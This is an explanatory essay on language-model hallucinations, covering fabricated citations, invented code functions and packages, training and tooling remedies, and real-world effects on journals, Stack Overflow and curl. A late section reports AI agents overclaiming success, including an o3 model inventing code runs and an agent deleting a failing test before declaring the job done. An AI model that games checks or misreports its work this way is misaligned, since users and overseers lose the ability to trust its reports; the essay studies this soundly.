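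Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with a database identifier. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in four large indexes. By this measure, 55.4% of all responses contained a fabricated reference, compared with 35.3% of those from the five models first released in 2026.

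The two studies tested different models. Topaz and colleagues included no model newer than May 2026, while GPT-6.1 Sol came out in September. Fabrication rates also varied widely among the 2026 models they averaged. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, so it fabricated references in at most about 24%. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in only 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references.

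The prompts differed even more. A model writing a literature review can choose which papers to cite and stick to famous ones it can cite accurately. Topaz and colleagues asked for the paper that belonged in one particular gap in a passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the printed reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. The researchers also asked for authors, a journal, a year and an identifier, which discourages a vague but honest answer.

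Topaz and colleagues also did not let the models search the web. In HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of claims with failed references from 38.6% to 7.0%. That drop is larger than the gap between Topaz and colleagues' 35.3% and a rate of 10%, so their figure is weak evidence about assistants that look up references before citing them.

The definition of "expired" also allows models to invent about one citation in ten on average, since a fifth of 55% is 11%. Both studies are consistent with models having improved greatly in ordinary use but still making errors when they have to name a specific, little-known paper from memory.

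A model can also name a real paper but cite it incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Topaz and colleagues found that Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of these references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. When the author list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the others. A reader who only checks that the title exists would miss these errors.

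The improvement is less complete for technical questions. Queen and Zou classify invented package names and hallucinations in niche fields as "weakened", meaning that the newest models still produce them, but less often than the original studies found.

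## Experiments that reduce the errors

Testing a remedy can also help identify the cause of an error. If giving a model the documentation stops it from inventing a function, missing information was probably part of the reason it invented one. But a remedy can remove errors without revealing their cause, as a spelling checker does with typing errors. Many remedies also change several things at once, and a remedy can fail because researchers applied it badly.

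### Supplying the documentation

For *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote 622 short Python tasks that each require one particular call to a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote a valid call 94% of the time for functions that appear more than 100 times, but only 39% of the time for those that appear ten times or fewer.

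The researchers then had each model write a first attempt at the call, used that attempt to search the documentation, added the result to the prompt and asked for the call again. When the search always found the right page, the share of valid calls from StarCoder2-3B, a small open coding model, rose from 41.8% to 88.8%. It rose to 86.8% with a short entry containing only the function's name and arguments, and to 52.7% with the name alone. Much of what the model lacked was therefore the list of arguments, which is consistent with the many invented arguments in *LibEvoBench*.

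Real searches often return the wrong page, so the experiment used a search that found the right one only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls.

| Documentation | Common functions | Moderately common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| For every task | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when the first attempt looked doubtful | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

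An attempt counted as doubtful if it named a function missing from the index or if the model gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

An irrelevant page probably led the model away from a call it already knew, so the first two rows alone don't show that documentation itself causes errors. Newer models may be better at ignoring such pages, but the experiment is a good reason to test a remedy separately on rare and common cases.

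A model can also know a function's arguments without knowing how to use it. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, 2025) found that documentation for less common libraries improved models' performance by 83–220%, and that example code helped more than descriptions or lists of parameters. Jain and colleagues checked only whether a single call had the right form, which may be why a list of arguments was enough in their test.

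In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models exactly the documentation each task required, which removed the need to search for it. On tasks for ndonnx, a little-used Python library, the share of correct programs rose from 12–35% to 45–56%, depending on the model. On tasks for Numba, which speeds up numerical code, it rose by less than five percentage points. The larger models could already solve some of the Numba tasks from general knowledge and hints in the starter code.

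In one of the remaining failures, a model had to smooth a series of numbers and called `ndx.average`, which does not exist, although the prompt included the documentation for the functions it needed. In another, the model used only real functions but divided by the sum of a row where the task called for the mean. Documentation cannot fix the second error, because the model already had the right functions and its mistake was in the calculation.

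*To See is Not to Master*, a 2026 paper on teaching models to use private libraries, also tested adding library source code or usage examples to the prompt. It reports that the usage examples helped on every measure, but that neither kind of material consistently matched its own teaching method.

### Real sources with the wrong content

A model can find a real source through search and still give a wrong answer. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 cited far fewer nonexistent sources when it had web search, but almost 30% of its claims still lacked support. The retrieved text makes an accurate summary more likely, but nothing checks the finished sentence against the page. Copying a link is also easier than restating an argument, so a model can link to the correct page and still misstate what it says.

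The model also has to judge what kind of page it has found. The programmer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, describes a Google search from December 2024 for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. Google's AI summary gave a plot, directors and a release date for "Encanto 2: A New Generation". It linked to a page with that title on a wiki where fans post ideas for films that don't exist. Some readers objected to calling this a hallucination, since the model had summarized the search results. Willison agreed that the model had done what it was supposed to do, but he faulted the larger system for not allowing for unreliable pages.

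In other cases, the error arises in the summary itself. In May 2026, *The New York Times* corrected an article that had quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The quotation was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as direct speech. A reader who checked only that he was a real politician with similar views would have missed the error.

### Checking code without running it

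Static analysis examines a program without running it. It can check, for example, whether a library has the function that the code calls and whether that function accepts the arguments given. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two existing tools, Mypy and Pyright, along with rules they had generated from the libraries' documentation. They ran these on Python programs that six mostly older models wrote for three benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the methods detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations.

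The researchers examined a sample of failures by hand to estimate how many hallucinations better static analysis tools could catch. They put the upper limit at 77% in one benchmark, 70.5% in another and 48.5% in the third. The detection rate of 85% exceeds all three limits because a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. In the sample from DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 56.7% of the hallucinations but correctly identified only 37.6%.

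One obstacle is that Python determines types while a program runs. Selecting one column of a table can produce a different type of object from selecting two, and a tool without access to the data may be unable to determine which type will result. Library authors also leave gaps in the type information that the tools rely on.

However, the ceiling partly reflects flaws in the benchmarks. In two of the three, more than 30% of the sampled "hallucinations" came from requests that did not clearly specify the program's input or output. A wrong guess about the format is not necessarily a hallucination, and an analyzer cannot detect a requirement that is missing from the request.

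A related method prevents invented names instead of detecting them. While the model writes, software blocks any token that would break the rules for the library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that this slightly reduced library hallucinations on one benchmark but had mixed results on the other two. In one example, the task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value with a line and a dot. The unrestricted model used an argument that the researchers classed as imaginary. The restricted model used only valid arguments but still did not make the plot horizontal, because the rules did not indicate which argument it needed.

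### Running the code

Running a program exposes invented functions, because Python stops with an error when it reaches a function that does not exist. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that this makes them a small problem. A programmer can fix the error or paste the message back into the chat, and coding agents often do this themselves. Prose has no equivalent test, so a reader has to check each claim. Willison considers code that runs but does the wrong thing a much greater risk, especially since good variable names and convincing comments make it look reliable.

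Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that 23% of GPT-4's programs on DS-1000 failed to run, while 29% ran but gave a wrong result. They then asked another model, o3-mini, to repair the programs that had failed to run.

| Model that wrote the code | Ran before repair | Correct before repair | Ran after repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 47.7% | 85.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3 | 73.1% | 42.7% | 82.3% | 44.3% |
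| Gemma 2 2B | 47.2% | 5.9% | 77.9% | 9.7% |

For GPT-4, only about one in five of the programs that ran after repair was correct. These programs had first failed for many reasons, not just invented names, but the result suggests that a program that fails to run often has other errors too. Repair can also make errors harder to notice, because the program now runs but is still wrong.

The paper concludes that imaginary features are hard to repair, but its figures are less clear. On DS-1000, their share of the remaining errors fell for all six models, including a drop from 8.1% to 1.9% for GPT-4. On another benchmark, the share rose sharply for the small models. A rising share does not prove that repair failed, since it can also mean that other errors were easier to fix.

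Running the code catches an invented function only if the program reaches the line that calls it, so a call in a rarely used branch may go unnoticed for months. Tests help, but as Klassert points out, a test suite can be incomplete and the requirements vague, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

Willison's argument is weakest for packages. Someone has to install a new package before running code that uses it. This step normally exposes the mistake, but in a slopsquatting attack the installation succeeds without an error and does the damage. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) points out that autonomous agents can install such packages too. An agent that installs whatever its code needs is particularly exposed, because no person looks at the name first.

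Results from earlier runs can also help with later tasks. Li and colleagues stored working examples and notes on past failures, then added the relevant ones to new prompts. This raised the share of correct programs by an average of 18.4 percentage points over methods that only retrieved documentation. The gain can't be credited to checking alone, because the stored notes also contain information about the library that the documentation lacked. The experiment shows that execution is useful, but it doesn't separate how much of the original problem came from missing checks and how much from missing knowledge.

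### Rewarding "I don't know"

Naboulsi's study of fake citations did not vary the reward during training, so it could not establish whether rewards cause guessing. Other experiments have varied it. *KARL* (2026) trained a model with a reward only for correct answers. The model stopped abstaining early in training, while its accuracy kept rising. This result supports the incentive account more directly than a survey of benchmarks does, but it doesn't show that leaderboards influence how companies train their models.

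*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. Granite-3.3-2B, a small model from IBM, almost never abstained when the penalty for abstaining was half a point, and abstained on every question when the reward was 0.3 points. With the same reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its accuracy also fell somewhat.

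The method did not reduce hallucination on open-ended questions. The model seldom answered these questions with "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows sometimes. This kind of failure therefore provides little evidence about what causes hallucination.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, got better results on open-ended questions. During training, another model compared each response with web pages and gave it 1 point if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Responses that admitted ignorance also earned a point, because they contradicted nothing. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. PopQA contains factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. The values marked "about"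 were calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Test | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2% | 26.8% | about 20% | about 18% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 28.3% | about 49% | about 44% | 27.5% |

The training removed far more wrong answers than right ones. When told to guess every time, the model was about as accurate as before training, scoring 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA. It had not learned new facts or forgotten old ones, so the improvement came from deciding better when to answer. This is the clearest evidence that failing to abstain contributes to false statements, separately from lacking knowledge.

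Longer answers changed in a similar way. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Scores on two coding tests held steady or rose slightly. The researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. When this penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward by writing short, uninformative answers.

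### When training produces too many refusals

Developers can also use the penalty scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues to reward models during training. *TIAR* (2026) describes one version, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. But training adjusts a model in small steps, which can lead to a policy other than the best one for that reward. *KARL* also found that with this fixed reward, abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell.

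Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question and *v* the corresponding log-odds, a number that rises and falls with *p*. In their simplest case, training changes *v* at a rate of

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,q-(1-q)L-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

- *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* is again the average score of an answer, with *q* the probability of being right and *L* the penalty for an error.
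- *v*₀ is the model's starting value, and β sets how strongly training pulls the model back toward it.

If every question had its own *v*, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. But the questions share the model's parameters, so many hard questions can lower *p* for the easy ones too. As *p* approaches zero, so does the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which multiplies everything in the brackets. The model then hardly ever answers, so it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to answer again. The pull toward its starting behavior, which should prevent this collapse, also weakens.

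Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model went on answering the easy ones.

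A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose the training questions to trigger the problem, so these results do not mean that every penalty for errors will cause it.

The proposed solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and how well the reported confidence matches the result. Developers then choose a confidence threshold below which the finished system abstains. In the smaller model, the method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

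### Unlearning invented package names

Abstaining is less useful when a program needs a package and a suitable one exists. Spracklen and colleagues tried to make a model replace invented names with real ones. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of requests and names the packages it needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a copy of the PyPI registry.
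3. Training makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. Once a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

In a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented package names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%. The model's average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped by 4.2 points. The starting rates are high because the researchers picked requests that caused many invented names.

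The smaller model's rate fell below 3% only when training both suppressed invented names and reinforced real ones. Suppression alone left it at 12.4%, and reinforcement alone left it at 12.1%. For a request about a Python web framework, the model at first favored two invented packages, `wsgi` and `asgi`. Training lowered their probabilities toward zero and raised those of two valid names, `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, to nearly one.

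The training reinforced only names that the model had written, so the model must already have been able to produce suitable ones. This suggests that some package hallucinations occur because the model chooses badly among names it has learned, rather than because it has learned no suitable real name. But the training also gave the model new information, because it used the registry to check which names were real.

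The test also doesn't show whether the improvement extends to unrelated tasks. The researchers started from 20 requests and tested the models on 40 new wordings of them, so the models may have learned only which packages suit those tasks.

### Checking references from memory

If a model can recognize some of its own errors, a second model might be able to check the first. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested this with references to research papers. It asked 12 language models to pick out the false references from a mixture of real and false ones, without looking anything up.

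Eight of the 12 models each flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of real papers from 2024 and 2025 as fake. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of the newer ones. A paper published after a model's training data ends may be as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one, and these models tended to flag unfamiliar papers as fake.

Two models with more recent training data did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.3% of the newer papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%. The models may have seen some of those papers in training, in which case the same problem would return with later papers. Opus may also have been more cautious about calling unfamiliar papers fake, but Kim and colleagues regard the evidence for this as preliminary.

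When few references are false, even a fairly low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. In a later run on papers from 2021–2023, Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the real ones. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 references were false, the model would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 151 real ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

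A checker needs a source outside the model, but access to one is not enough. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases of research papers, it detected 96.7% of false references, up from 83.7% without them, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of real ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to call a paper fake as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks some real papers.

Kim and colleagues reduced the false alarms by having an ordinary program check each reference against databases first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. The best version detected 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this performance as an upper limit for other settings.

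The rule that a missing record means a fake works much better for software packages than for research papers. PyPI lists every package that programmers can install from it, so a name missing from PyPI isn't a valid PyPI package. No database lists every research paper, so a failed search for a paper is a reason to look further.

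## Errors in published work and daily use

Most laboratory tests grade what a model writes before anyone has checked it. In daily use, a person usually reads the text or runs the code before sharing it and can correct it, so the errors that reach other people are the ones this person missed.

### Nonexistent references in research papers

References are a convenient place to measure such errors, because a cited work either exists or does not. In an audit from May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked for a work with the same title as each reference:

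1. A program searched for the title in an index built from two databases of scholarly works, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, and the researchers extracted the remaining titles again more carefully. This left 1.54% without a match.
3. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They called whatever they still could not find "unmatched".

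An unmatched reference is not necessarily invented. Some have formatting errors, and others cite real works that the databases do not cover. Such references were around long before chatbots, and their share stayed fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier share as ordinary error and count only the increase as hallucinated. In simplified form:

$$\text{hallucinated share}=\text{unmatched share now}-\text{unmatched share before language models}$$

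If 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are unmatched now, then 140 of 10,000 new references would be unmatched, and about 40 of those would be hallucinated. The method estimates the total for a large collection but cannot identify which 40 are hallucinated, so it gives no grounds for accusing any particular author.

The table shows the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

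| Collection | Contents | References checked | Hallucinated share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published, peer-reviewed articles | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

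If the trends continued through the end of the year, these collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose papers had already passed peer review. The researchers checked only a tenth of its recent papers, so they appear to have scaled up the count from that sample to the full collection.

Language models are probably the main cause of the increase, because it was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more such signs. Other changes after 2022 could also have contributed, such as a shift toward sources that the databases cover poorly.

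Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound. They looked only for titles that do not exist, so they did not count real titles with invented authors. They also accepted any title that Google Scholar showed in the reference lists of multiple papers, so they could miss an invented title that several papers cite. Google Scholar contains a growing number of cited works that no one can trace to a real publication.

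The errors are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points. Errors spread this thinly are hard to catch by sampling. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

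Moderators and journals removed only some of the errors. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected were hallucinated, a much higher rate than in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts it accepted. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. That figure excludes preprints that no journal in PubMed Central published, some of which reviewers may have rejected partly for their references. Rates were lower in top journals and higher in the least influential ones, with no steady trend in between.

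Researchers whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 27% to 73% less before 2023, depending on the collection, than researchers who wrote similar papers. They may have known the literature less well and so had more trouble noticing nonexistent papers. The invented references tended to credit prominent people. The real people among the named authors had 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, in which a familiar name led the model to credit him with a paper he had not written.

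The data end in the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so they do not show whether newer models' lower fabrication rates in laboratory tests have led to fewer invented references in print.

### Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

Programmers met the same problem within days of ChatGPT's release. On December 5, 2022, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because the average rate of correct answers was "too low", its moderators said, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The site first called the ban temporary but kept it and extended it to other generative AI. The policy covers everything except users' profiles, including posts that would otherwise be acceptable (Stack Overflow, 2022).

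A ban on only wrong answers would have been hard to enforce because ChatGPT could write a convincing answer in seconds, while a volunteer might need much longer to find the mistake in it.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, compared Stack Overflow with a Reddit forum. Answers on Stack Overflow received more upvotes after the ban, which suggests that readers thought they were better. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers contributed. Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since readers can vote for a wrong answer that looks right.

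The ban was a response to the first version of ChatGPT, so it is evidence only about the models of 2022. The curl project's experience covers a longer period and includes a marked improvement.

### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations in phones, cars and other devices. For years, the project paid people who found security flaws in it. During 2025, its maintainers received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist.

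The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), shows in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the supposedly faulty function in one of these reports did not exist. The report also included a session with a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, and the memory contents from a crash, but both the session and the crash were invented. Such evidence would normally persuade a maintainer that the reporter had reproduced the problem.

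Stenberg tried several remedies, which he described in a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its payments on February 1, 2026.

The reports soon improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Around 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood began. Maintainers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend.

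In October, Stenberg (2026) confirmed in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since spring. He objects to calling the new reports "slop" because they are typically accurate, though far too long. Many include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw, so maintainers can run it to check the claim.

Better models are probably part of the explanation, but ending the payments also removed a reason to submit reports without checking them. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects using curl's numbers.

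The remaining errors are of a different kind. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, sent curl a list of 45. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the maintainers judged them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

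The last report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault in the code. They mostly erred in judging how much the fault mattered, which is a failed inference rather than an invented fact. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

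Accurate reports still take a long time to check. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000.

The curl project also receives proposed code changes that their contributors may not understand. Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*, suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-generated explanations because they cannot explain the change. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

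### The feature that ChatGPT invented

The company Soundslice made a false statement true. Its website turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play and edit. In 2025, its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters.

*Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played, which Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty discovered this after weeks of confusion, when he tried ChatGPT himself. The company considered posting a disclaimer but decided to build the feature because new users kept arriving and expecting it.

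The mistake is plausible in the same way as `pandas.read_jsonl`, since a website that reads sheet music could well read tablature too. Holovaty was happy to help the users but uneasy about basing his company's product decisions on misinformation. Attackers exploit similar errors when they register package names that models have invented.

Holovaty could identify the error because he knew his own product, but the users had no reason to doubt the advice until the upload failed. When an assistant makes a false statement about what it has done, the user may have no similar way to test it.

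### Assistants that report work they did not do

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

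One possible reason is that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had obtained a number, it had no record to consult and could only produce a plausible account. Even with a record, a model's explanation can differ from its internal computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it described how it had added numbers.

OpenAI tested a related error by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real use, the company found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to claim success falsely because doing so can earn a high reward in training.

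Both models are now old, but newer coding agents make similar false claims. Researchers have measured these in several ways:

- Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined thousands of real sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and from Transluce's own work. A language model flagged sessions in which the agent oversold its success. It marked a case as severe if the behavior was blatant or had serious consequences.
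- Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but they judged single reports instead of whole sessions.
- Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of which files they had opened. A report counted as misleading if the agent had skipped files and either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.
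- One part of *AgentSWE* had coding agents modify other agents, then compared what the modified agents reported with what they had done.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Transluce sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |
| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-chat reports with any false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| *AgentSWE* | Runs with at least one contradicted report | 13 of 33 |
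| Tosato | File reviews that were incomplete and misreported | about 55% |

The second and third results come from the same collection, so most of the gap between them must come from their different definitions. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, then checked off the conversion as complete. Many of the claims Yang and colleagues counted were less serious, such as saying that a fix worked when the agent had not checked all the conditions it mentioned.

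The 55% is the product of two rates. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed about 1.8 times as many of the defects planted in the files as agents that had read everything. Agents covered more files when told to delegate to other agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

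Other tests found fewer problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents on small projects where they could take a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most agents never took the shortcut and then reported success, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without pointing out the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

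*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed to have finished but its code failed hidden tests. Yet the two agents whose logs the researcher could read, Claude Code and Codex CLI, had run the project's tests before their final message in all 288 steps. In one of the 13 cases, the agent claimed to have finished but also mentioned in the same message that its own tests were failing because a package was missing.

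Claims of success are the ones to check first. They made up 69% of the false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified. In the parts of *AgentSWE* where agents built or improved other agents, nine of the agents' reports conflicted with the logs, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In the 21 reports where agents said they had failed or only partly finished, none was wrong about that.

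Training may encourage these claims. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to simulate the results of tool calls while another model scored its predictions. The first model began adding assurances of success to the results, and its scores rose even though its predictions did not become more accurate. But some automated judges are harder to mislead. In an earlier experiment they cite, persuasive text with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

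An agent's log usually contains enough evidence to expose a false report, but developers often read the report so that they do not have to read the log. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, its log and instructions based on their catalogue of false claims, the model scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower.

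When users did challenge a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. About 40% of user messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

### Why readers miss the errors

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and judged 77% of them too wordy. They also showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person.

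The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, mainly because it was thorough and well written. They overlooked the incorrect information in its answers 39% of the time. They usually noticed obvious errors but often missed errors they could confirm only by running the code or reading the documentation.

The 52% figure describes the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, so it is out of date. The results on readers may be less dated, because the difficulty of checking an answer does not depend on which model wrote it. But the sample was only 12 people, and the 39% figure could be quite different in a larger group.

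In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

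Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressions of doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

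These experiments used general knowledge and medical questions, so they are indirect evidence about programmers, who can often test an answer. They suggest that a model can mislead people through its tone as well as its factual errors. A well-calibrated model that expresses doubt only when it is likely to be wrong would help readers decide what to check.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. In the same survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, up from 31% a year earlier, and 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that are almost right. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

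People may miss these errors partly because checking becomes less rewarding as models improve. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an answer properly. If half the answers are wrong, a careful reader finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If 2% are wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours, and a reader who stops checking will seldom notice any difference.

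## Whether the errors show a lack of understanding

People usually assume that someone who writes clearly about a subject understands it. Hallucinations are an obvious reason to doubt that this holds for language models. Some researchers go further and argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. The best-known versions of this argument date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and their predictions have since been tested on later models.

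### Form without meaning

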